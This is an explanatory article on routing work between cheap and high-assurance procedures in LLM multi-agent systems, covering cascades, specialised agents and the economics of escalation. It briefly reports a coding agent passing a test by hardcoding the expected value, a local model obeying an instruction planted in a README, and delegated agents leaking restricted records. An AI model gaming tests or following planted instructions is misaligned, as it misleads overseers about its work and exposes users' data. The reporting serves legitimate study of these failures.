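# Routing Routine and Difficult Cases in LLM Multi-Agent Systems: Specialised Agents, Cheap Procedures and High-Assurance Checks

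## Routine cases, difficult cases and procedures of different cost

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. It processes text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of one. Companies that sell access to models usually charge for every token that goes in or comes out. According to *Planner-as-Router* (2026), a large model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus costs 5 to 25 times as much per token as a small one such as Claude Haiku. An organisation with thousands of requests a day therefore has good reason to save the large model, and other expensive precautions such as a second attempt or a review by a member of staff, for the requests that need them. Routing means making that choice for each request.

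An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and tools. The model proposes a step, such as looking up an order, software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop continues until the work is done. The tools let an agent act as well as answer, for instance by issuing a refund. Developers restrict a specialised agent to a narrow job through its instructions, tools, training or a combination of these. An agent for returns, for example, might have no access to the tool that changes delivery addresses. A multi-agent system contains several agents that pass work or messages to one another. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) formally defines it as a set of agents, a graph of which agents may message which, and a protocol that picks the first agent, picks the next one after each turn and decides when to stop. Gao,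 Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, use the term more loosely for any workflow with more than one model-driven component, so a few solvers and a summariser that only exchange text qualify.

A case is one unit of incoming work, such as a question, a customer request or a computer task. The cheap procedure is the default way to handle a case, usually with one agent or one model call. A high-assurance procedure costs more because it adds a step or resource meant to reduce errors, such as a stronger model, more attempts, several agents, a human or a verifier. A verifier is a model call, program or person that checks a proposed answer or action before the system accepts it. A case is routine if the cheap procedure handles it about as well as the costly one. It is difficult if the cheap procedure is likely to fail on it, whether or not a costlier procedure would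 succeed.

A router decides which agent or procedure receives a case. Some routers decide once, before any procedure runs. A cascade runs the cheap procedure first and passes the case to a costlier one if the result looks inadequate. Escalation means moving a case from a cheaper to a costlier procedure at any point.

### Two requests to a shop

Suppose a shop's service agent can read orders and stock levels, and can record returns, exchanges and refunds. A customer writes "return this shirt". The cheap procedure finds the order, checks that the return period is still open, records the return and confirms it. A high-assurance procedure would add another check before recording the return, and perhaps a question to the customer. It would nearly always produce the same result, but it would take longer and cost more.

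The next customer writes "exchange it if the blue one is in stock, otherwise refund me". The order of the steps matters here, and a single agent working quickly can miss half of the instruction. It might report that the blue shirt is out of stock and stop without issuing the refund. Or it might record the refund first, which may make the exchange impossible. The high-assurance procedure checks the stock before choosing between the two. It then drafts one action, and a verifier compares it with the original request before anything changes in the shop's records.

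In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) use almost the same request to explain a service system they built and tested on simulated shop and airline tasks. Their router checks for what they call operational coupling, which means several requested actions, several orders, a fallback, or anything else that lets one step interfere with another. Message length doesn't matter, so a long, detailed message that asks for a single return can stay on the cheap path, but the one-line request about the blue shirt should leave it.

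### Three properties of a case

People may call a case "hard" because the cheap procedure is likely to fail on it, because a failure would have serious consequences, or because a more expensive procedure would do much better. Often only some of these are true of a case. Cancelling an order worth several thousand pounds may be as simple as any other cancellation, so the cheap procedure rarely fails, but a mistake is expensive. A shop may have no procedure that can answer a question about how a shirt will look after two years of washing, because nobody has the information. A wrong guess would do little harm, and a more expensive procedure would do no better.

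Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Select-then-Solve* that two question sets with similar failure rates can gain very different amounts from a more elaborate procedure. They kept the model fixed and compared six procedures, ranging from a direct answer to loops with web search, planning or self-criticism. With GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, direct answers failed on 80% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and on 72% of those from GAIA, whose tasks call for web search and other tools. On the exam, a procedure in which the model criticises and revises its own answer used 9.4 times as many tokens and raised the score from 20% to 22%; the best of the six procedures reached only 26%. On GAIA, a procedure that alternates reasoning with tool calls used 4 times as many tokens and raised the score from 28% to 72%.

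Each of these samples had only 50 questions, so the two-point gain amounts to one question and could easily be noise. The 44-point gain amounts to 22 questions and is fairly easy to explain, since the tasks needed web access and the direct answers had none. Escalation helped where it supplied something that was missing, but it can also do harm. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 to reason step by step before writing code, its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 85% to 70%.

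In many cases, the choice of procedure doesn't change the outcome. Gao and colleagues compared single agents with multi-agent teams example by example, and in about 80% of examples both succeeded or both failed. The teams used 4 to 220 times as many input tokens. Their advantage also shrank as models improved. On a set of basic Python problems, a team outscored a single agent by 16 points in earlier work with ChatGPT, but by 1.2 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later model. Whether a case is routine or difficult therefore depends on the model and procedure, and a router tuned to last year's model may keep escalating cases that no longer need escalation.

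Some routers base their decisions on how much escalation would improve the answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), describes a translation router whose developers found that the best signal for routing was the large model's improvement over the small one. It also describes a system that does not escalate queries that no available model can answer, since escalating them would be wasteful.

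The cost of a failure needs separate treatment because a router's two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A missed case stays on the cheap procedure when it should have been escalated, and can end in a wrong result. A needless escalation wastes money and time on a case that the cheap procedure would have handled. Most of the methods that Moslem and Kelleher reviewed combine both mistakes into one score, which does not distinguish them. To do so, an operator has to set a price of error, the amount it would pay to avoid one wrong result, and weigh that against the cost of escalating.

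### Where the decision can sit

A router can act before work begins, during the work, after an answer is produced, or just before an action takes effect. The later it acts, the more information is available and the more money has already been spent.

Before work begins, the router has little more than the request to go on. In the shop, it would detect "otherwise refund me" and send the case straight to the careful procedure. A correct decision at this stage avoids a failed attempt and can save a good deal of time on easy cases. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) gives the example of a factual multiple-choice question that a model answered directly in 2.1 seconds. An agent that searched and reasoned in several steps took 123.9 seconds to reach the same answer. A router can also do more than choose between a simple procedure and a careful one. The router in *AgentGate* (2026)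 can have a request processed locally, delegate it to a particular agent, split it into parts or reject it.

Some difficulties appear only once the work is under way. "Return this shirt" looks routine until the agent opens the customer's account and finds the same shirt in two orders. Chen and colleagues found that most of the shop conversations their router escalated had opened with a request that could pass for routine. A router that runs during the task can respond to what has turned up so far. The router in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) uses the task history at every step to choose a small or a large model for the next step, in tasks that typically run to more than 20 steps.

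Choosing a model for each step is difficult because the steps depend on one another. If a small model gets the first step slightly wrong, the error affects every later step, however capable the later models are. A router that treats each step as a separate question cannot account for this. *AgentRouter* (2026) addresses the problem by giving the router information about the steps already taken. The paper estimates that 55–70% of the steps in its developers' own business deployments needed no frontier model, so the possible savings are large, though other companies' workloads may differ.

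A cascade routes after a model has answered, so the router can judge an actual result instead of predicting one. This suits work that is easy to check, such as code that a program can test. However, every escalated case incurs the cost of two attempts, and *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that the savings shrink when the cheap model fails often. The problem is worse inside an agent's loop, where the cascade starts again from the cheapest model at each step, with no record that this model failed on the previous one. According to the calculation in *Brick* (2026), the overhead therefore grows with the number of steps.

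A cascade also rests on the assumption that a bad first attempt does no harm beyond the wasted work. The system can discard a bad answer, but running the case again with a better model will not recover a refund sent to the wrong customer. The last position is therefore between the agent's choice of an action and the action itself. In the system of Chen and colleagues, once a conversation has escalated, the verifier checks only actions that would change the shop's records, while messages and lookups go through unchecked. The four positions can be combined, and this system uses several of them. Its router examines each new customer message until the conversation escalates, and the verifier then checks any changes to the records.

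### History and present state

Cascades are older than language models; face-detection software used them by 2004. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the idea to commercial language models. Their system sends a query to a list of models in turn. A small trained model scores each answer for reliability, and the system stops once a score passes the threshold for that position in the list. On a task of reading gold-market headlines, it accepted the answer of a small model, GPT-J, if the score was above 0.96, then tried a second model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and otherwise called GPT-4. This cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 points more accurate. At other settings, the system matched the best single model for 59% to 98% less money, depending on which of three datasets it ran on, so the often-quoted 98% is the most favourable figure. Ong, Almahairi and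 colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, chose the model before any answer was generated. They trained a router to estimate the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given query, and sent the query to the strong model if that probability was at least a threshold α. Raising α saves money but lowers quality. On a set of open-ended questions, their best router recovered half of the quality gap between the weak model and GPT-4 while sending GPT-4 13% of the queries; random routing needed to send 49%. Routers trained only on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site did about as badly as random routing on exam questions and school mathematics, which were unlike the queries in their training data. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) used a cascade inside a multi-agent system, moving a step to a more expensive model when the cheap one kept breaking the required format or repeating an action.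 Gao and colleagues then routed requests between whole procedures, a single agent or a team, either by having a model rate each request's difficulty or by running the single agent first and checking its output.

By 2026 there were dozens of routing methods. Moslem and Kelleher classify them by when the system chooses a route, what information it uses (the query, data about the models, the answer, user feedback) and how it computes the choice, from a fixed threshold to a policy that keeps learning during use. Their survey, like most of the research, covers routing between separately trained models. Zhou and colleagues describe the choice between procedures for a fixed model as largely unexplored.

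Even for models, the results are difficult to compare. Moslem and Kelleher tabulated methods tested on the same benchmarks and found no common metric, model pool or way of counting cost. Every method beat at least one of the baselines its developers chose, which is weak evidence that it would beat the other methods. Few developers had tested what happens when incoming queries drift away from the training data. The survey also found no method that both uses the cheap model's answer and keeps adapting after deployment. Routers that learn during use base their decisions only on the query, while cascades use the cheap model's answer but keep the thresholds their developers set.

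## Dividing work among specialised agents

Developers can specialise an agent through its instructions, tools, training or a private collection of documents. These methods have quite different effects on cost, errors and the damage an agent can do.

### What narrowing an agent changes

A role instruction such as "you are a contract lawyer" uses very few tokens. It can set the tone, the order of work and the format of the answer, but it adds no legal knowledge, because the model has had the same training either way. Long instructions that set out a firm's rules do add knowledge, though a general agent could read the same rules.

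*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested whether prompted roles need separate agents when every agent runs on the same model. At each step, such a workflow sends the model one role's instructions and the history so far. A single agent can add the same instructions to one continuing conversation, and the model should then respond in the same way. The paper proves this for workflows where tools are deterministic, routing depends only on the visible history, and the model samples with the same randomness. On benchmarks in coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, run mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one agent playing all the roles matched the separate agents at lower cost.

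The saving comes from caching. A model can store the results of processing a text and reuse them when the conversation continues. Let L_t be the length of the text visible at step t, and ΔL_t the length of the part added since the previous step. Separate agents without a shared cache process about ΣL_t tokens of input, while the single agent processes only about ΣΔL_t. The proof assumes that all roles see the same history, so it does not cover a design that hides the author agent's reasoning from a reviewer. Still, if agents differ only in their prompts, a developer should probably try a single agent first, especially as Gao and colleagues found that teams lose much of their advantage as models improve.

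Restricting an agent's tools limits damage more effectively than giving it instructions. A returns agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund, whatever text its model produces, while an instruction not to issue refunds only makes one less likely. A short tool list also saves a little money, because the agent loop sends the tool definitions to the model at every step.

A restriction on one agent can fail if that agent can ask another for help. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated company workflows and ran each with ten models. In one workflow, an employee asked an assistant a harmless planning question. The assistant could search only a public directory, so it passed the question to a specialist in personnel, finance or security that could read full records. In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received information they had no permission to see. The researchers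 had deliberately made this workflow vulnerable by encouraging the specialist, in its instructions, to trust the assistant and answer completely. The specialist could also look up which fields the employee had permission to see, but never did. When the researchers attached the employee's permissions to every request, no restricted information leaked in 20 further runs with one model.

Spending limits can fail in a similar way. In another workflow, five service agents could each grant a customer up to $20 without approval. Company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforced this. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each payment was within the $20 limit. A system that limits each agent's spending therefore also needs to enforce a limit on the total.

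Giving an agent access to a private collection of documents reduces errors on questions that depend on them, such as whether a contract complies with a company's own rules. It also gives the model more text to process and creates a risk that the agent will leak private information. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of one job. This can make a small model good enough to replace a large one on that job, but the developer has to collect examples, run the model and repeat the training when the job changes. Fine-tuning also doesn't limit the damage an agent can do. For example, a fine-tuned model with a refund tool can still refund the wrong customer.

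### Subject, step or difficulty

Dividing work by subject, with one agent for billing and another for legal questions, matches how most organisations already divide their documents and permissions. The subject is also usually clear from the request. But some requests cross subjects, such as the exchange-or-refund request, which involves stock, orders and payments. Agents can then lose or change details at each handoff.

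Ma and colleagues studied a workflow in which six roles handled a customer's request for an 18% discount. A finance manager had tentatively supported the discount, but the committee that could approve it had never seen the request. Only the first agent read the original discussion, and 137 of 146 first summaries left out how tentative the support was. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misinformed the customer about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Errors about approval most often began in the customer database, where the status field offered only four values. Adding fields for the approver did not help. The final email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields, compared with 9 of 30 without them.

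Dividing by type of step suits work in which an agent alternates between reading, editing and checking. The router can identify the type with little guesswork because the history records every tool call the agent makes. A search command means reading, a command that changes a file means editing, and a test command means checking. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* describes an experimental router of this kind from LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to models from different companies. The router uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, for reading, Claude Haiku 4.5 for checking and Claude Opus 5 for editing. It switches models only after two consecutive calls of a new type, since an agent in the middle of an edit may briefly reread a file.

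On nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the router cost $1.51 and Opus alone cost $2.82, a saving of 46%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison includes only the nine of the router's 12 tasks that both set-ups solved, so their success rates are equal by definition. The router's full run cost $3.12, so the other three tasks cost $1.61, more than the nine combined. Khalil gives no Opus cost for those three.

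Difficulty is much harder to observe, because no tool call reveals it. Khalil points out that a difficulty classifier inside a coding agent's loop will rate nearly every prompt "hard", since every prompt is a programming task with tools attached. Human ratings are also a weak guide to how much work an agent will do. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on all 500 SWE-bench problems, which experts had rated by how long a developer would need. The rank correlation between these ratings and the tokens used was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. About 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

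The models also forecast their own token use poorly, even after inspecting the code. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, and most forecasts were too low. Nor did the models stop early on problems beyond their ability. They generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. Success rates were lower on problems where the models used more tokens, but token use is only a proxy for the chance of failure. Better forecasts may be possible, since *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) showed that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task. Routers that predict difficulty before any work begins rely on other signals.

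Even a step's type can be a misleading guide to how much judgment it needs. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), an article by an engineer who runs such systems, gives the example of "update the config to match", which looks like a mechanical edit but may require deciding which of two values is right. Mane therefore divides steps into judgment and labour, and counts a step as judgment if nobody can write its acceptance check before the step runs. He assigns labour to the cheapest model that passes the check, and judgment to the strongest model.

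Mane and Khalil seem to disagree about checking, which Khalil's router gives to a small model. A small model may be adequate for running tests and reading the log, but deciding whether a passing test proves anything is harder. Mane gave a coding agent a task where an honest attempt would fail the test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using small models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code.

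### The cost of reading

An agent resends the accumulated history to the model at every step, so most of the money goes on input. In Bai and colleagues' runs, an average coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and input dominated the cost. Mane cites an estimate from Vantage, a cost-tracking company, that input makes up about 85% of a typical session's cost. When Bai and colleagues analysed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by phase, exploring the code took 30% of the steps, fixing it 34% and validating the fix 17%. In every phase, the largest cost was rereading text from the cache, although providers charge far less for cached text.

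Switching models loses this discount at first, because one model cannot use another's cache. At the prices that Bai and colleagues list for GPT-5, reading a 100,000-token history costs 1.25 cents from the cache and 12.5 cents without it. A router that keeps switching to models that have not yet read the history can therefore lose part of the money it saves. Shorter handoffs avoid most of this cost, and Mane recommends giving a reviewer the specification and the finished change, without the session that produced them. But a short handoff also made the finance manager's tentative support look like approval, so the saving depends on knowing which information the next agent doesn't need.

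### The case for small specialised models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that agent systems should use small models by default and call large ones only for general reasoning and open-ended conversation. It counts a model as small if it runs at a useful speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models by default, with large ones reserved for work such as complex reasoning and safety-critical judgment.

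Belcak and colleagues argue that most agents use so little of a general model's ability that a small model trained for the job should be enough. An agent's instructions confine the model to a few repetitive jobs, and other software has to read its output, so a single reliable format matters more than breadth. A small model should also be cheaper, as they put the cost of running a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning takes only a few hours on a graphics processor, and the agent's everyday work supplies the training data.

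To convert an existing agent to use small models, a developer would first log its model calls and remove personal data. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for fine-tuning. The developer would then group the calls into recurring tasks, choose and train a small model for each, and repeat the process as usage changed. Belcak and colleagues estimate that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which simulates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates graphical programs. They based these estimates on what each system does and did not test them by replacing any models.

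Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, and so should do better even on a narrow task. They argue that the studies behind this claim leave out fine-tuning, and that agent systems break complex problems into steps too simple for the difference to matter. Their evidence includes xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. But those two are general models from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A specialised model has to keep up with each new generation, and rebuilding it on a newer small model requires another round of training.

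The other objection is that many specialists can be expensive to run. A provider can keep one general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialist's server may sit idle between requests, and someone has to maintain it. If a specialist costs F to train and run until its next retraining, and saves s per call before these fixed costs, it breaks even after F/s calls. A company with ten specialists needs enough traffic for each one to break even. Belcak and colleagues accept that the objection is valid and say the answer varies from case to case.

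Recent measurements partly support both sides. In Khalil's full run, the cheap reading model handled 73% of the steps for 14 cents. Mane found that a local model with 27 billion parameters came close to a frontier model at making changes that Mane had already specified. However, its usable speed on the same machine varied about tenfold with the serving software and settings, which suggests how much upkeep is involved. In a separate test, the local model followed an instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 and solved the fewest problems of the eight models, so a low price per token does not guarantee a low total cost. All of these were general-purpose models, so the results are better evidence about which model to choose than about the value of training a specialist.

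### How a task finds its specialist

The simplest method is a fixed table like Khalil's, which assigns one model to each type of step. Looking up a model takes almost no compute and the result is predictable, but somebody has to update the table when the agents change. Alternatively, each agent can publish a description of itself. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent's card lists its name, description and skills, and a router can match a task to a skill. The card does not cover how well the agent does the work or how much it costs.

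*LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposed the LLM Delegate Protocol to fill this gap. Each agent has an identity card with more than 20 fields, including its model, a quality score from 0 to 1, its typical response time and its cost. Prakash compared routing by these cards with matching by skill name and with random choice, using 30 tasks and three small models on one computer. On easy tasks, card-based routing sent work to the smallest model and took an average of 2.9 seconds, compared with 34.8 for skill matching. Across all tasks, however, it was slower, at 85.6 seconds compared with 67.4 for skill matching and 42.2 for random choice.

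The cards did not improve answer quality either. A separate model gave the answers an average of 6.80 out of 10 with the cards, 7.43 with skill matching and 6.95 with random choice, and the differences could easily be noise. With only three agents, random choice picks the best one a third of the time, so the cards might compare better in a larger pool.

Prakash filled in the cards for this test, but in an open market the agents' owners would probably do it, and they would have a reason to exaggerate. In a follow-up, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), Prakash simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality by enough to top the ranking. Choosing the agent that claimed the highest quality gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice and 0.95 for routing by true quality. Relying on claims was worse than random choice in only 10 of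 36 variations, because exaggeration had to be fairly common and large to have this effect.

In a test with Claude models on ten tasks, routing by claims also scored lower than random choice (8.90 against 9.30). But routing to the model known to be best also scored 9.30, so verified information gave no advantage over random choice in that test. Prakash proposes labelling each score a router uses with its source: the agent itself, its observed performance, a trusted issuer or an external benchmark. The router could then ignore unsupported claims.

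### Bidding for a contract review

Agents can also bid for a task by stating how well and how quickly they would do it. Ma and colleagues tested this with a software contract worth $180,000 a year. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, had 12 hours to get a review. A legal, a commercial and a general agent, all running on the same model, submitted bids. The orchestrator chose one and summarised that agent's report on a form with no space for the reviewer's identity. An approval agent then made its decision from the summary alone.

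The contract had three planted defects. It required 90 days' notice to stop renewal, but company policy allowed at most 60, and it capped liability at three months, below the required minimum of twelve. The decisive defect was a clause that let subcontractors process data anywhere in the world, subject to "commercially reasonable safeguards". Company policy required data to stay within the European Economic Area unless the contract met specific conditions. The clause's wording looked unremarkable, and only the legal agent had the tool to read the policy.

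The orchestrator gave the review to an agent without that tool in 149 of 240 runs (62%). The rate ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% with Mistral Large 3. Overall, the general agent received 57% of the reviews and the legal agent 38%. On the decisive clause, the legal agent earned 84% of the available marks and the general agent 35%. Reviews could earn half marks for partly detecting a defect.

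Exaggeration doesn't explain the general agent's success. Ma and colleagues also had each agent review the contract alone, and the general agent's self-ratings matched its measured ability almost exactly. The commercial agent overrated itself the most but received only 5% of the reviews. The deadline is a better explanation. The legal agent's instructions led it to quote several days for the job, while the orchestrator's instructions made the 12-hour limit its main performance measure. Changes to the set-up support this reading, though each row below rests on only 30 runs:

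| Change to the standard set-up | Reviews sent to an agent without the policy tool |
|---|---|
| None | 23 of 30 |
| No incentive to stay busy | 19 of 30 |
| A second round of bids | 18 of 30 |
| A written register of verified abilities | 16 of 30 |
| No time pressure on the orchestrator | 6 of 30 |

Removing the time pressure also raised the average score on the decisive clause from 38% to 72%. The effect of a second round of bids could be due to chance. A fixed rule that sent every contract review to the agent with the policy tool would have prevented the misrouting without any bids, but it would also have caused some missed deadlines.

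Most of the misrouted reviews did not end in a bad approval. Only 6 of the 240 runs combined all three failures: the reviewer did not fully detect the clause, the summary omitted the warning, and the approval agent let the contract through. Ma and colleagues then added a check that blocked signing without evidence of a substantive legal review of the current contract. All 20 further runs ended in escalation, which was correct because every contract had planted defects. However, the test included no sound contracts, so a check that escalated everything would have scored just as well.

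## When escalation is worth its cost

A check that sends every contract to a careful reviewer will catch the bad ones, but the company also pays for careful review of the sound ones. Whether this is worth the money depends on how much an error costs and how many errors the review prevents.

### The rule for one case

Let V be the price of error. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the cheap and the costly procedure get a particular case wrong, and let c₁ and c₂ be their running costs. Let D be the cost to the operator of any extra delay. The expected total cost is c₁ + Vp₁ with the cheap procedure and c₂ + D + Vp₂ with the costly one. The costly procedure has the lower total, and escalation pays, when

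V × (p₁ − p₂) > (c₂ − c₁) + D

The left side is the value of the errors that escalation should prevent, and the right side is the cost it adds. Suppose the shop's cheap procedure gets 40% of requests like "exchange it if the blue one is in stock, otherwise refund me" wrong, while the costly one gets 10% wrong and adds 28 cents per request. Ignoring delay, escalation pays once an error costs more than 0.28 ÷ 0.30, or about 93 cents. If escalation also makes the customer wait an extra minute, which the shop values at 50 cents, the threshold rises to $2.60.

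The rule depends on the difference between the two error rates. If both procedures fail on a difficult case 90% of the time, the left side is zero and escalation isn't justified, however serious an error would be. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports a similar result on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. For three low-priced models, none of the more elaborate procedures improved on a single direct attempt, and two other models solved none of the 30 tasks directly. People's ratings of difficulty are also a poor guide to how much extra calls will help.

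An easy case can also be worth escalating. If the cheap procedure errs on 2% of ordinary cancellations and the expensive one on 1%, escalation pays once an error costs more than $28. A shop might reasonably decide that wrongly cancelling an order worth several thousand pounds costs more than that and wrongly cancelling a shirt costs less, so it needs more than one estimate of what an error costs.

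### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical example, an imperfect router handles 1,000 cases, 200 of them difficult. The cheap procedure costs $0.02 per case and errs on 2% of routine cases and 40% of difficult ones. The costly procedure costs $0.30 per case and errs on 1% of routine cases and 10% of difficult ones. The router escalates 80% of the difficult cases and, by mistake, 10% of the routine ones, for a total of 240 escalations. The example assumes that delay adds no cost.

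| Policy | Running cost | Errors | Total if an error costs $1 | $5 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything cheap | $20.00 | 96 | $116 | $500 | $1,940 |
| Routed | $87.20 | 47.2 | $134 | $323 | $1,031 |
| Everything costly | $300.00 | 28 | $328 | $440 | $860 |
| Perfect router | $76.00 | 36 | $112 | $256 | $796 |

Compared with handling every case cheaply, the imperfect router costs $67.20 more and prevents 48.8 errors, or $1.38 per error prevented. Using the costly procedure for every case costs another $212.80 and prevents 19.2 more errors, or $11.08 per error prevented. Routing is therefore the best of the three practical policies if an error costs the shop between about $1.38 and $11.08. The shop should escalate nothing if an error costs less than that, and everything if it costs more.

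A perfect router would widen the range to between $0.93, the break-even price for a single difficult case, and $28, the break-even price for a single routine case. The imperfect router's upper limit is much lower because it misses 40 difficult cases. These are only 5% of the cases left on the cheap procedure, but they account for 12 of the 19.2 errors that the costly procedure would still prevent.

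Escalating 240 cases at random would also cost $87.20, but it would leave 79.7 errors. The router's ability to tell cases apart therefore prevents about 32 errors per thousand cases. Random escalation never beats the better of the two uniform policies, because its cost and errors both lie on a straight line between theirs.

Whether routing saves money depends as much on the mix of cases as on the router. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases were difficult and the router made mistakes at the same rates, it would escalate 16 difficult cases and 98 routine ones. Routing would then save money only if an error cost more than $5.52. A router that tests well on a balanced set of cases may therefore disappoint an operator whose traffic is nearly all routine.

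### Paying for the cheap attempt first

The router in the table routes each case before any work begins, so an escalated case costs 30 cents. In a cascade, it costs 32 cents because the cheap procedure has already run. If a cascade escalated the same 240 cases, the total would be $92.00, and the cascade would be the best policy over a slightly narrower range, from $1.48 to $10.83.

The difference is small because the cheap attempt costs a fifteenth as much as the costly one. At 15 cents per cheap attempt, the router would cost $186 and the cascade $222. Routing would then be best between $0.74 and $5.94, and the cascade between $1.48 and $4.06. A customer whose case is escalated also waits for both attempts, which can matter more than the money.

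At the original prices, the cascade, which examines an answer before deciding whether to escalate, costs $4.80 more per thousand cases than the router. If an error costs $5, the cascade covers this extra cost by preventing one more error per thousand cases than the router does.

Once the cheap attempt is over, its cost no longer matters to the decision. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the resulting rule for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger one at any moment. The agent should escalate if its probability of success is below

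q − c₂/V + r/V

where q is the stronger agent's probability of success, c₂ is the cost of escalating, including delay, and r is what the first agent would still spend to finish. After a complete attempt, r is zero. At $5 per error, the threshold for a difficult case in the example is 0.90 − 0.06, or 84%, and for a routine case 93%. The formula compares escalating now with finishing the job, so it leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. Shaikh also proves a limit on the losses from using estimated probabilities in place of true ones. The limit depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, meaning whether answers rated 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time.

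If the system escalates to a person who is always right, q equals 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − c₂/V. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this version in *Act or Escalate?* and test whether language models follow it when they decide for themselves whether to escalate. They gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for that kind of case. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this figure.

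Telling a model the costs of errors and escalation helped only sometimes. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. When told the costs, Qwen3.5-9B made the correct decision 64% of the time, up from 62%, and 79% of the time when it could also reason at length. A fine-tuned version made almost no mistakes, but its prompts stated the accuracy, so it had little to do except multiply. An operator can do that multiplication in ordinary software and use the model, or a separate predictor, only to estimate the probability.

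### Routing and cascading under a budget

Many operators set a budget instead of a price of error. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, work out how to get the highest average quality for a given average cost. For each query x, the router should choose the model i with the largest value of

q̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ(x)

where q̂ is the estimated quality of the model's answer, ĉ is its estimated cost, and λ is a number that the operator tunes until the average cost meets the budget. If two models tie, the router may have to choose between them at random to spend exactly the budget.

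If quality means the probability of a correct answer, this is the earlier rule with λ equal to 1/V, so a price of error of $5 corresponds to a λ of 0.2 per dollar. An operator that fixes a budget therefore implicitly sets a price of error. It may be worth calculating that price, because a budget that looks prudent can imply that avoiding a mistake is worth less than 50 cents to the company.

Dekoninck and colleagues treat a cascade as the same choice made repeatedly. After each answer, the router compares stopping with running the next model, the next two, and so on. It treats each sequence as a single model whose cost is the sum of its models' costs and whose quality is the expected quality of the best answer in the sequence. Looking several models ahead matters because the next model may be no better on this query while the one after it is much better.

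In their example, a small model has given a long answer with only 30% confidence. The router now estimates the quality at 0.3 if it stops and 0.6 if it also runs the large model, with total costs of 1 and 3 units. With λ at 1, stopping scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and continuing scores 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, so the router returns the small model's answer. With λ at 0.1, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so it runs the large model.

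Most cascades use a simpler rule and continue whenever the latest answer's score is below a fixed threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this is optimal only if the best decisions would stay the same under three assumptions: the later models' expected quality is the same for all queries, each model's cost is too, and running a further model is worth exactly as much as that model's own answer. For example, a threshold would escalate a question about how a shirt will look after two years of washing because the small model's score is low, even though nobody can know the answer. The fuller rule would stop if the router could predict that the large model could not answer it either.

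A cascade still has to run its models in a fixed order. *Cascade routing*, which Dekoninck and colleagues propose, removes this restriction. At each step the router can choose any combination of models that includes those already run, so it can start with the large model or return to a small one. It then runs the cheapest remaining model in that combination and chooses again. With k models there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, but the router can skip many of them. If including a model worsens a combination's trade-off between quality and cost, the optimal strategy never uses a larger combination that contains all the same models.

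### Estimates made before and after an answer

These rules need estimates of quality, which a system can make before or after generating an answer. The earlier estimate might come from a small classifier trained on the models' past successes and failures. The later one can also use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or the result of testing the answer. A cascade is worthwhile only if the later estimate is much better, because otherwise the system could have sent the query to the right model at the start.

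The choice of method depends strongly on this, as the results of Dekoninck and colleagues show. The scores below are average quality, in percent, over budgets ranging from the cost of the cheapest model to that of the most expensive. The improved cascade is their version that looks ahead.

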